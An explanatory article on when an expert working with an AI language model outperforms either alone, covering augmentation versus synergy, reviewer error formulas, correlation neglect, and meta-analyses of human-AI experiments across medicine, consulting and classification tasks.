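# Experts working with AI language models: when the pair beats either alone, and for how long

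## What is a centaur, and what counts as beating both partners?

A centaur is a person and a large language model working together on one task. A large language model (from here on, a model) is a system trained on text to answer questions and carry out tasks in words or code. The person is often a professional such as a doctor, lawyer or programmer. Researchers can measure whether the two do better together than either does alone, and the answer varies a good deal with the task.

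A doctor whose patient's symptoms fit several diseases might type a summary into a chatbot and ask what else it could be. General practice trainees in Germany described much the same habit in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study. They typically listed possible diagnoses themselves first, then used the model to check the list. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded", one of them said.

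Such a case raises three questions. Are the doctor's diagnoses better with the model than without it? Are they better than the diagnoses the model would make with nobody correcting it? And will the answers hold as models improve and as doctors who rely on them get less practice?

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that bears on the first two. Fifty physicians worked through vignettes, written case descriptions that stand in for real patients. A randomly chosen group could use OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside the usual reference sources. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with the model, 74% for physicians without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The model helped the doctors little, if at all, and those who had it scored well below the model alone.

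The word "centaur" comes from chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a match in León, Spain, in which both sides consulted computers. He called the format "advanced chess", but computer-chess players were writing of "centaurs" by 2001, the earliest use O'Toole (2026) reports in *centaur / reverse centaur*. Management researchers later borrowed the word for consultants who split a job between themselves and a model, and called those who interwove their work with the model's "cyborgs". *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use* applies both words to clinicians.

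The term "centaur" is used in different ways. *The Digital Centaur as a Type of Technologically Augmented Human* reserves it for someone who solves problems better with AI than either could alone. In *Effective Generative AI*, Saghafian and Idan (2024) use it for an algorithm trained partly on experts' intuition. They report that, in work with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients, an algorithm that included this intuition did better than the algorithm without it, which did better than the experts. That result concerns how to build an algorithm and is not evidence about a doctor consulting a chatbot. The plain sense of the term, a person and a model working on one task, has the advantage of leaving open whether the pair succeeds.

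### How a model answers, and how people misjudge the answer

A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text to make these predictions accurate, then train it further so that its continuations are useful answers. This basic procedure does not look up facts. Many products add a search engine or a store of documents, but the model still composes its answer token by token.

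The same process therefore produces both true and false sentences, and they can read alike. An invented answer, which most of the literature calls a hallucination, is a fluent statement that is false or has no source but is presented as fact. It might be a drug dose that appears in no guideline, or a ruling that no court issued. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, add that a model's reasoning is hard to inspect, which limits how well a clinician can judge its reliability.

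A person working with a model can err by accepting its wrong answers (over-reliance) or rejecting its right ones (under-reliance). Under-reliance gets less attention but may matter just as much. As one explanation for their result, Goh and colleagues proposed that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though they did not test this.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Some authors, including Abdulnour and colleagues, use the term almost interchangeably with over-reliance, but over-reliance is an outcome and automation bias is one of its main causes. A doctor who carefully checks a wrong answer and still accepts it has over-relied on the model without showing automation bias. The review by Abdulnour and colleagues cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong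 answers that a model gave to clinical scenarios. That figure measures over-reliance, but it doesn't show how many of those students had checked the answers carefully.

A doctor who accepted every answer from the model would score the same as the model, and one who rejected every answer would score the same as an unaided doctor. To beat both, the doctor has to judge well which answers to accept, or contribute something the model lacks.

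### Augmentation and synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards. Augmentation means that the pair does better than the human alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than the human alone and better than the AI alone. Write H for the human's score, M for the model's and P for the pair's:

- augmentation = P − H
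- synergy = P − (the larger of H and M)

A positive number means the pair has passed the test. Synergy can never exceed augmentation, because the larger of H and M is never smaller than H. The two are equal when the human is the stronger partner. When the model is stronger, synergy is lower than augmentation, so a pair can pass the augmentation test and fail the synergy test.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that contains both situations. Participants judged hotel reviews as real or fake, or sorted pictures of birds, and saw an AI system's prediction for each item. The AI was a predictive classifier, not a language model, but the arithmetic is the same.

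| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

In the hotel review task, people who could overrule the classifier made the result worse, so a website that wanted to catch as many fakes as possible would have done better to use the classifier alone. This task still looks like the greater success if augmentation is the only measure. In the bird task, both partners improved the result. The interface, the pool of participants and the accuracy of the AI were the same in both tasks, so a better classifier or interface does not explain the difference.

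The right standard depends on the options available. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues regard augmentation as a suitable measure. If a doctor must sign the diagnosis, for example, a hospital needs to know whether its doctors do better with the model than without it. An organisation that is free to use the person, the model or both needs to know whether the pair achieves synergy. Most people who praise such partnerships have synergy in mind, as Kasparov (2010) did in *The Chess Master and the Computer* when he recalled hoping for "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

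### The three-way comparison

Testing for synergy requires a three-way comparison, which scores the human alone, the model alone and the pair on the same tasks. Few experiments do this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a pooled analysis, run and updated by AI agents, of experiments with generative AI. The analysis includes 1,955 comparisons between a pair and a human alone, from 420 papers. Only 171 of those comparisons, about 9%, also have a score for the AI alone.

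The other 91% cannot show whether there was synergy, however well they were run. Suppose a trial finds that lawyers score 60 points on a drafting task unaided and 75 with a model. The published scores don't show whether the model alone would have scored 65, in which case the pair beats both partners by at least 10 points, or 85, in which case the pair does 10 points worse than the model alone.

The third arm, the model alone, has to work on the same cases under the same scoring. Somebody also has to write the model's instructions, so its performance always depends partly on human skill, and a better prompt raises the score that the pair must beat. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that experiments that measured the AI alone may differ systematically from those that did not. The comparison also leaves out tasks that neither partner can do alone, although these might be the best reason for working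 together.

The score for the model alone also depends on when it was measured. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models score higher on many tasks. If M rises faster than P, a pair that showed synergy one year will fail the same test the next, even if the professional has not become any worse. Answering the third opening question therefore requires repeated measurement.

### Reading an effect size

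Experiments use different scales: percentage correct, a grade from 1 to 10, minutes per case. To pool them, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from their average. Hedges' g is this ratio with a small correction, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups:

g = J × (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

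J = 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)

Without J, the ratio tends to be too high in small samples. The correction reduces it by about 4% in a study with two groups of ten people, and by less than half a percent with two groups of a hundred.

If exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the group with a model averages 5 points more than the group without, g is about 0.5. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 puts the average member of the better group above roughly 69% of the other group. For augmentation, Vaccaro and colleagues report a pooled g of 0.53. They reverse the sign for measures such as completion time and error rate, so a positive g always means the pair did better. A negative g on the synergy test means the pair did worse than its stronger member.

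Any such number varies somewhat from sample to sample, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The interval for the pooled 0.53 runs from 0.45 to 0.61, well above zero, so the average gain is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. But 0.53 is an average over very different experiments, and a particular hospital or law firm may see a much larger gain, or a loss.

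The physicians' trial needs more cautious interpretation. After statistical adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it, with an interval from −4 to 8. The data are therefore compatible with slight harm, no effect or a modest benefit, while a large benefit is unlikely. *Augmentation or erosion?* rightly treats this as a null result within limits, which does not prove that the model makes no difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, with an interval from 2 to 30, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the lead very uncertain.

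### Better at what?

"Better" can mean more accurate, higher in quality as graded by experts, faster or cheaper, and a pair can do better on one measure and worse on another. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) gave 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group a strategy case in which the interview notes held clues that changed the meaning of a spreadsheet. They designed the case so that GPT-4 would struggle without guidance.

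| Group | Correct recommendation | Time spent, against no model | Grade for coherence and persuasiveness, against no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 84.5% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 18% less | 18% higher |
| GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting | 60% | 30% less | 25% higher |

The graders did not know the right answer. A manager who didn't know it either would have seen fast, well-argued reports and concluded that the model was a success. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) attributes the errors to over-reliance, as consultants tended to trust the model's analysis and followed it to the wrong conclusion. The experiment did not test the model alone, so it shows that augmentation failed on accuracy but does not measure synergy.

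Expert grades are often the only option where a task has no single right answer, as with a memo or a treatment plan, but graders can reward presentation. Time is easier to measure, and medical trials usually report it separately. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the diagnosis trial, physicians with the model took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, a difference that chance could explain. Even if all results are converted to Hedges' g, a gain of 0.5 in speed and a gain of 0.5 in accuracy are worth quite different things to a patient.

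Accuracy can be a misleading measure when some errors are far more serious than others. Vaccaro and colleagues mention radiology and bail decisions, where it may be worth keeping a person who catches rare but very serious errors even if the AI is more accurate on average. They suggest weighting each kind of error by its severity. As an invented example, suppose that on 1,000 scans the model alone makes 50 errors, 5 of them dangerous, while the pair makes 60, 1 of them dangerous. If a dangerous error counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the model's weighted total is 545 and the pair's is 159, so the pair does better on this measure despite being one percentage point less accurate.

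## When can a pair beat its stronger partner in principle?

For synergy, the person and the model must make complementary errors, meaning errors on different cases, and there must be some way to tell whose answer to take when they disagree. A doctor and a model that miss the same diagnoses cannot correct each other. If they miss different ones but nobody can tell which of them is right, and the doctor picks between their answers at random, the pair will on average score halfway between the two partners.

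### Opportunity, risk and the perfect chooser

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities that limit how accurate the pair can be. Opportunity is the share of cases on which the human is right and the model is wrong. Risk is the share on which the model is right and the human is wrong, so using the human's answer would replace a correct one. A perfect chooser, which Shi and colleagues call an oracle router, picks the right answer whenever either partner has it.

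Suppose a doctor and a model separately diagnose the same 100 patients:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 10 |

The doctor scores 70 and the model 80. The perfect chooser scores 90, because it fails only on the 10 patients whom both got wrong. It beats the model by 10 points, which is the opportunity, and the doctor by 20, which is the risk. Its lead over the stronger partner is always the smaller of these two margins. A doctor who is right on only 10 of the cases the model gets wrong can therefore add at most 10 points to the model's score.

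The partners' separate scores do not reveal this ceiling. A doctor who scores 70 and a model that scores 80 could have anything from no room for synergy to 20 points of it:

| How the errors fall | Both right | Doctor only | Model only | Both wrong | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor misses everything the model misses | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| The example above | 60 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
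| Errors are independent | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 94 |
| Errors never coincide | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Real pairs have no perfect way to choose between their answers. If the diagnosis in the example is a yes or no, the doctor and the model disagree on 30 patients, and the model is right on 20 of these. The pair beats the model only if whoever settles the disagreements gets more than 20 of them right. That is hard for the doctor, who is a party to every disagreement and was wrong in two thirds of them. Shi and colleagues measured an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5% in one of their comparisons, but the rules they tested for choosing between the answers gained almost nothing on average.

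The perfect chooser sets the upper limit for a pair that only chooses between two finished answers, but some pairs do more than choose. A doctor and a model might discuss a case and reach a diagnosis that neither proposed at first, which would give one of the 10 patients in the bottom right cell a correct diagnosis. In long work, the pair can also choose part by part. A lawyer may keep the model's wording for one clause of a contract and replace it in the next, so each clause counts as a separate case.

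### When human review helps

Under human review, the model answers first and the person decides what to change. Three numbers determine the result. The model has accuracy a. The reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. The pair's accuracy P is the right answers that survive plus the wrong answers that the reviewer corrects:

P = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

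Subtracting the model's own accuracy gives the reviewer's net contribution:

P − a = (1 − a)c − as

Review helps while the first term is larger than the second. Rearranged, the condition is:

a < c / (c + s)

If a reviewer corrects 30% of the model's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers, the pair is more accurate than the model alone only when the model's accuracy is below 0.30 / 0.32, or 93.75%.

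| Model's accuracy | Points gained by correcting | Points lost by spoiling | Net effect | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.0 | 1.6 | +4.4 | 84.4% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 1.8 | +1.2 | 91.2% |
| 93.75% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 93.75% |
| 98% | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.4 | 96.6% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As the model improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change to wrong ones, so the same habits go from adding 4.4 points to subtracting 1.4. The formula compares the pair with the model alone, so it can be used to test for synergy only where the model is the stronger partner.

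The formula also shows why a reviewer should often leave the model's answers unchanged. Suppose the doctor in the 100-patient example replaced all of the model's answers with their own. They would correct 10 of its 20 errors (c = 0.50) but spoil 20 of its 80 right answers (s = 0.25). The limit would be 67%, below the model's 80%, and the pair would score 70, the same as the doctor alone. The reviewer in the table corrects only 6 of the 20 errors but spoils very few of the right answers, and so reaches 84.4.

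*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) uses the same arithmetic for models that revise their own answers. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends it to repeated revision and shows that accuracy settles at c/(c + s). By the same formula, a second human reviewer with the same c and s would raise accuracy from 84.4% to 87.4%, and a long chain of such reviewers would bring it close to 93.75%. The same chain would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 98% to about 93.75%. The predicted gains are optimistic, because the first reviewer fixes the easy errors and leaves the hard ones for the next.

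### What moves the limit

Only the ratio of c to s determines whether the condition is met, so spoiling half as many right answers helps as much as catching twice as many wrong ones. The condition is easiest to apply in odds. A model with 98% accuracy gives 49 right answers for every wrong one, so c must be more than 49 times s. A reviewer who catches 30% of the model's errors must therefore spoil fewer than about one in 163 of its right answers.

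| Change | c | s | Review helps below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.02 | 93.75% |
| Reviewer catches twice as many errors | 0.60 | 0.02 | 96.8% |
| Reviewer spoils half as many right answers | 0.30 | 0.01 | 96.8% |
| Errors become harder to see | 0.10 | 0.02 | 83.3% |

The last row matters because c is unlikely to stay constant while a rises. A better model may stop making the errors that a professional spots at a glance but keep making subtle ones. People also miss a larger share of things that are rare. In a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, radiologists missed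 more cancers when the test images were mixed into their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, than in a test set where it was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in airport screeners and describes it as stubborn.

These experiments involved searching images, so the percentages may not apply to a lawyer checking a model's memo. An experiment in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* is closer to that kind of review. Participants checked the boxes that a simulated detection system had drawn around letters. The more accurate the system was, the more often they accepted a box around the wrong letter. Their overall accuracy still rose because the system made fewer errors.

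Effort may decline too. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to spend on each project. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI always raises total output. If the worker overrates it, they cut their effort too much, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. Qi and Wang derived this result mathematically and did not test it on workers. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) assumes that reviewers never spoil a right answer (s = 0), so the limit is 100% and review can never lower accuracy. Even then, if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the payment needed to keep a reviewer checking grows without bound as the AI approaches perfection.

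A modest decline in c is enough to make review harmful. If the model improves from 80% to 90% while c falls from 0.30 to 0.15, review subtracts 0.3 points, whereas it would still have added 1.2 points had c stayed at 0.30.

Unequal costs can move the limit much further. If a model error that gets through does K times as much harm as a right answer that the reviewer spoils, review reduces total harm while

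a < cK / (cK + s)

With c = 0.30, s = 0.02 and K = 10, the limit rises from 93.75% to 99.3%. In 1,000 answers from a model with 98% accuracy, the reviewer catches 6 errors and spoils about 20 right answers. Accuracy falls, but the review is worthwhile because the 6 errors would have done as much harm as 60 spoiled answers. If instead a spoiled answer does ten times the harm of a missed error, as when a doctor cancels a correct urgent referral, the limit drops to 60%.

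Checking also takes the reviewer's time. If a check takes 30 minutes and each missed error takes ten hours to fix, a check that finds every error saves time overall only when more than 5% of drafts contain one. If the check finds only 30% of errors, that threshold rises to about 17%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer given the true error rate checked either everything or nothing in almost every review, and switched between the two near the break-even point.

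### Counting the same evidence twice

People tend to treat agreement as confirmation. When a doctor suspects a disease and the model suggests the same one, the doctor becomes surer. How much surer the doctor should be depends on whether the model had evidence the doctor lacked.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before a doctor reads a scan, and the scan raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A model reads the same scan and also gives odds of 4 to 1. The probability is still 80%, because both estimates come from the same scan. If they came from two independent pieces of evidence, the odds should be multiplied, giving 16 to 1, or 94%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

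In this simple case the doctor becomes overconfident but does not change the diagnosis. Overconfidence does harm when the doctor acts only above a threshold, such as operating only above 90%, or when other evidence points the other way. Suppose the patient's history divides the odds of disease by six. The correct odds are then 4 to 6, or 40%, and the doctor should lean against the diagnosis. Counting the scan twice makes the odds 16 to 6, or 73%, and the doctor diagnoses a disease that the patient probably doesn't have.

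When the expert and the AI rely on independent evidence, their agreement should carry a lot of weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A person with one flag has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, and a person with two independent flags has an 83.1% chance. If both flags came from the same blood test, the second would add nothing and the chance would remain 6.5%.

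*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes this mistake in a mathematical framework for yes-or-no decisions. Each partner has some cues, or pieces of evidence, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the model's cues that the person already has. The framework describes the person by how well they allow for the overlap and how much weight they give the model (trust). Someone who gets both right never does worse with the model than either would alone. If the person ignores the overlap, the best performer can be the pair, the person alone or the model alone.

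Which of these occurs depends on the overlap and on how much information each partner has. Write τ for a partner's information, which corresponds to an accuracy of Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person who ignores the overlap and gives the model full weight gains from it only if

τ(model) > (2λ − 1) × τ(person)

and the pair beats the model only if

τ(model) < τ(person) × (1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / 4λ

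For a person who is right 76% of the time alone, these formulas give the following ranges:

| Share of the model's evidence the person already has | Model lowers the person's accuracy if it is right less than | Pair beats both if the model is right | Model does best alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | up to 81.6% of the time | 81.6% |
| 70% | 67.3% of the time | 67.3% to 78.8% | 78.8% |
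| 90% | 73.6% of the time | 73.6% to 76.8% | 76.8% |

At 90% overlap, synergy is possible only within a range about three percentage points wide. At 50% or less, even a weak model helps, because at least half of its evidence is new. Amin and colleagues, who include the same researchers, express the benefit of assistance as the value of the model's new information minus a penalty for misusing it. A more accurate model does not necessarily raise that benefit, since it may only be better at things the person already knows.

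Lower trust in the model reduces the harm from double counting, because the repeated evidence gets less weight, but it also makes less use of a strong model's advice. A person who ignores overlap can therefore sometimes be more accurate with less than full trust, and teaching people to trust a model more could make some of them less accurate.

The evidence that people make this mistake with language models is weaker than the theory might suggest. Kong and colleagues applied their framework to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a model. In the sample they analysed, the workers' accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with a model. Those with GPT-4o reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88%. Those with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b did about as well as that model alone. The estimated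 overlap was low, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored it completely. The main loss came from under-reliance, as workers gave the model little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. A rule that chose between the worker's answer and the model's, using the worker's confidence and the model's record, would have gained 2.6 points with GPT-4o.

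Experts may differ from these online workers, since a specialist and a model trained on the specialist literature could share much more evidence. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) discusses a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and ignored that the predictions were not independent of what they already knew. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

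### What theory can guarantee

A person who knew exactly how reliable they and the model were, and how their errors were related, would never do worse on average by consulting the model, because they could always ignore it. Formal guarantees differ mainly in how much of this knowledge they assume.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) uses a statistical formula to combine two partners' answers and confidence. The formula must first be fitted to cases with known answers, to estimate how accurate each partner is and how strongly their confidence scores are correlated. The theory assumes that the underlying scores are normally distributed. If two partners are equally able and their scores have correlation ρ, their combined signal is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times as strong as one partner's. In the paper's data, from people and older image classifiers, the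 correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine and about 0.7 between two people. For equally able partners, these correlations would make the combined signal about 20% and 8% stronger, respectively.

In that work, Steyvers and colleagues ask whether a person and a machine beat both two people and two machines. This is a slightly different test from synergy, and it is the relevant one for a clinic deciding whether its second reader should be a colleague or a computer. The mixed pair beats both alternatives only within a fairly narrow range where the person and the machine have similar accuracy. Lower correlation widens that range, but even with no correlation, the mixed pair loses its advantage if the gap in ability is large enough.

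*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) covers the case where nobody knows how the two partners' errors are related. Each partner gives a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". Each is perfectly calibrated, so exactly 90% of the cases to which a partner gives 90% turn out to be "yes". A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a decision, for example by averaging them or by siding with the more confident partner. The theorem states that any rule guaranteed to do at least as well as the *less* accurate partner must, in effect, always follow the same partner.

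A small example shows how a sensible rule can fail. A doctor says "yes, 90%" in 80 cases and is right in 72. In 70 of the 80 the model is certain of "yes", and correct. In the other 10 it says "no, 80%", and is right in 8. Both are perfectly calibrated, but all of the doctor's errors fall among the 10 disagreements, where the doctor is the more confident. Now add 80 more cases with the roles reversed:

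| Cases | Doctor right | Model right | Right when siding with the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 where the doctor is more confident in disputes | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| 80 where the model is more confident in disputes | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| All 160 | 150 | 150 | 144 |

The rule does worse than either partner. Calibration is measured across all of a partner's cases, but the pair needs to know how reliable that partner is when the other disagrees.

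The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that such rules usually fail. It also covers only rules that use just the two probabilities, whereas a doctor can look at the patient again. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around this limit. If the partners' errors are independent, combining their answers can reliably help. Where independence is doubtful, as it usually is with a person and a model, records of past cases can show which partner to follow in which kind of case. The theorem also allows one exception. One partner can make all the decisions while the other, if calibrated, safely overrides only those it is completely certain are wrong. In the review formula, such a reviewer has an s of zero.

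In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a person who knows their own accuracy and can see how the model's predictions relate to theirs, but does not know how closely the model's predictions track the truth. People using a new model on a new task are often in this position. Scientists, for instance, can collect a thousand predictions about possible experiments in an afternoon, but may need years to run the experiments. The person assumes only that the model's predictions have some minimum association with the truth, δ.

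If the two partners' errors have zero or negative correlation, that assumption is enough. The person works out which part of the model's prediction they could have predicted from their own, and shifts their estimate a little in the direction of the remainder. This lowers their average squared error whatever the model's true quality, provided it meets the minimum. If the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain from this kind of adjustment exists only when

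γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's predictions that is error)

where γ is the largest covariance between the two partners' errors that the person considers possible. An expert whose predictions are half error can tolerate a γ of up to half of δ. For one whose predictions are only a tenth error, the limit is a tenth of δ. The guarantee is therefore hardest to obtain for the best experts. It is also a guarantee of augmentation and not of synergy.

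Byun and Wilder then measured how strongly GPT-5's errors correlate with human errors. The correlation was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Prompts that asked for contrarian or different reasoning made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. A forecaster can still gain from a model whose errors resemble their own, but they need a record of scored forecasts to learn how much weight to give the model's new information.

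## What do the pooled experiments show?

A pair can beat both partners only if their errors differ and someone can tell whose answer to take. To find out how often that happens, researchers have pooled several hundred experiments in meta-analyses, which average many results and give more weight to the more precise ones. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. Critics reply that most of the older experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

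### Older kinds of AI, 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, 74 qualified. These reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments compared several groups or used several measures. Most of the AI was not generative, and a typical system classified images or predicted a number. For 65 of the effect sizes, the experimenters simulated the AI's output instead of using a working system.

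| Comparisons | Number | Augmentation (g) | Synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The 95% interval for augmentation runs from 0.53 to 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. The interval for synergy runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so on average the pair did slightly worse than the stronger partner alone, and the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

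Pairs did better than either partner alone when the human was the stronger of the two, but when the AI was stronger, as in two thirds of the comparisons, they scored about half a standard deviation below the AI alone. A simple average of two partners can never beat both, so the people who were stronger than their AI must have used its advice selectively. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it, which would fit the bird and hotel review experiments. It may also matter that in more than 95% of the systems the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, since a weaker human could then overrule the AI when it was right.

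Decision tasks require a choice between options or a number, while creation tasks require an open response such as a text or an image. Pairs did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone on decision tasks, and better on creation tasks. The difference between the two types of task is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks is not, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release on the review, described pairs on many creative tasks as "often better than the best of humans or AI working independently", which is more confident than the pooled estimate justifies.

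Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit a pair because they combine invention with routine filling-in, which an AI can do well. But on these tasks, the pair's lead over the AI alone (1.07) was about twice its lead over the human alone (0.52), so the AI of that period was usually the weaker partner. Creation tasks may therefore have favored pairs partly because the human was stronger than the AI. If so, that part of the advantage should shrink as models get better at writing.

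Pooled synergy also rose with the year of publication, from −0.56 for 2020 to 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of progress, though slow compared with the progress of AI itself.

### Generative AI

In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, did most of the work that the researchers had done by hand for the earlier review. The agents started with 1,759 records and reached 15,495 by following citations to and from every paper that qualified. One OpenAI model read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 records. Another, GPT-6 Astra, read the full texts, kept 420 papers and extracted the averages, standard deviations and group sizes. The agents repeat the search on a schedule, so the results will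 change as new papers appear.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had a model from a different company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, recheck a random 30 at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the original ones on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts, where the mismatches arose because it could not open the paper. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data. That is encouraging, but even when a sample of 30 shows no errors, up to about 10% of all the papers could still contain them, and two models may misread the same paper in the same way.

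| | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

The two reviews share almost no studies, which makes their similar results more convincing. Better AI did not turn the average loss into a gain, and the upward trend of 2020 to 2023 did not continue. The size of the loss is less certain, since it shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments. The augmentation figures are probably somewhat too high, because in both reviews the smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Neither review found clear signs of this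 pattern for synergy.

The 171 effect sizes that allow a test of synergy come from 54 experiments, whereas 451 experiments contribute to the augmentation figure, so the 0.53 and the −0.35 describe largely different sets of studies. Each test of synergy also depends on how researchers scored the model alone. Two analyses of ChatBench, an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2025), reached different results for this reason. In the sample that Kong and colleagues took from its data, GPT-4o alone scored 88%, slightly more than the people who used it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from the same experiment but put GPT-4o alone at 71% and the smaller Llama-3.1-8b at 39%. In their analysis, people working with either model outscored both the model alone and people alone. The gap between the two scores for GPT-4o suggests that the analyses used different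 questions or tested the models under different instructions, which changed whether the pair outscored GPT-4o alone.

*AutoAnalysis* links division of labour, in which the person and the AI handle different parts of the task, to both augmentation and synergy. The 2024 review had only four effect sizes of this kind, from three experiments. In one, physical therapists gave an AI system feedback on particular features of a patient's case, and the system then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, against 87% for the AI without that feedback and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, a classifier kept the images on which it estimated that it would be more confident than a person and passed the rest to people. Together they were 84% accurate, against 75% for the classifier alone and 67% for people alone. In the third, people edited an AI's summaries of posts. The edited summaries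 scored 5.5 out of 7, while those people wrote alone scored 5.8.

The link between division of labour and synergy in the newer data has a p-value of 0.031. If there were no real link, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Testing ten independent features with no real effects would give about a 27% chance of at least one p-value this low. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways from those that don't, so the result is a stronger reason to run controlled experiments than to reorganise work.

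In the newer studies, explanations of the AI's output were associated with larger augmentation. But in the 2024 review they made no significant difference, and pooled synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without.
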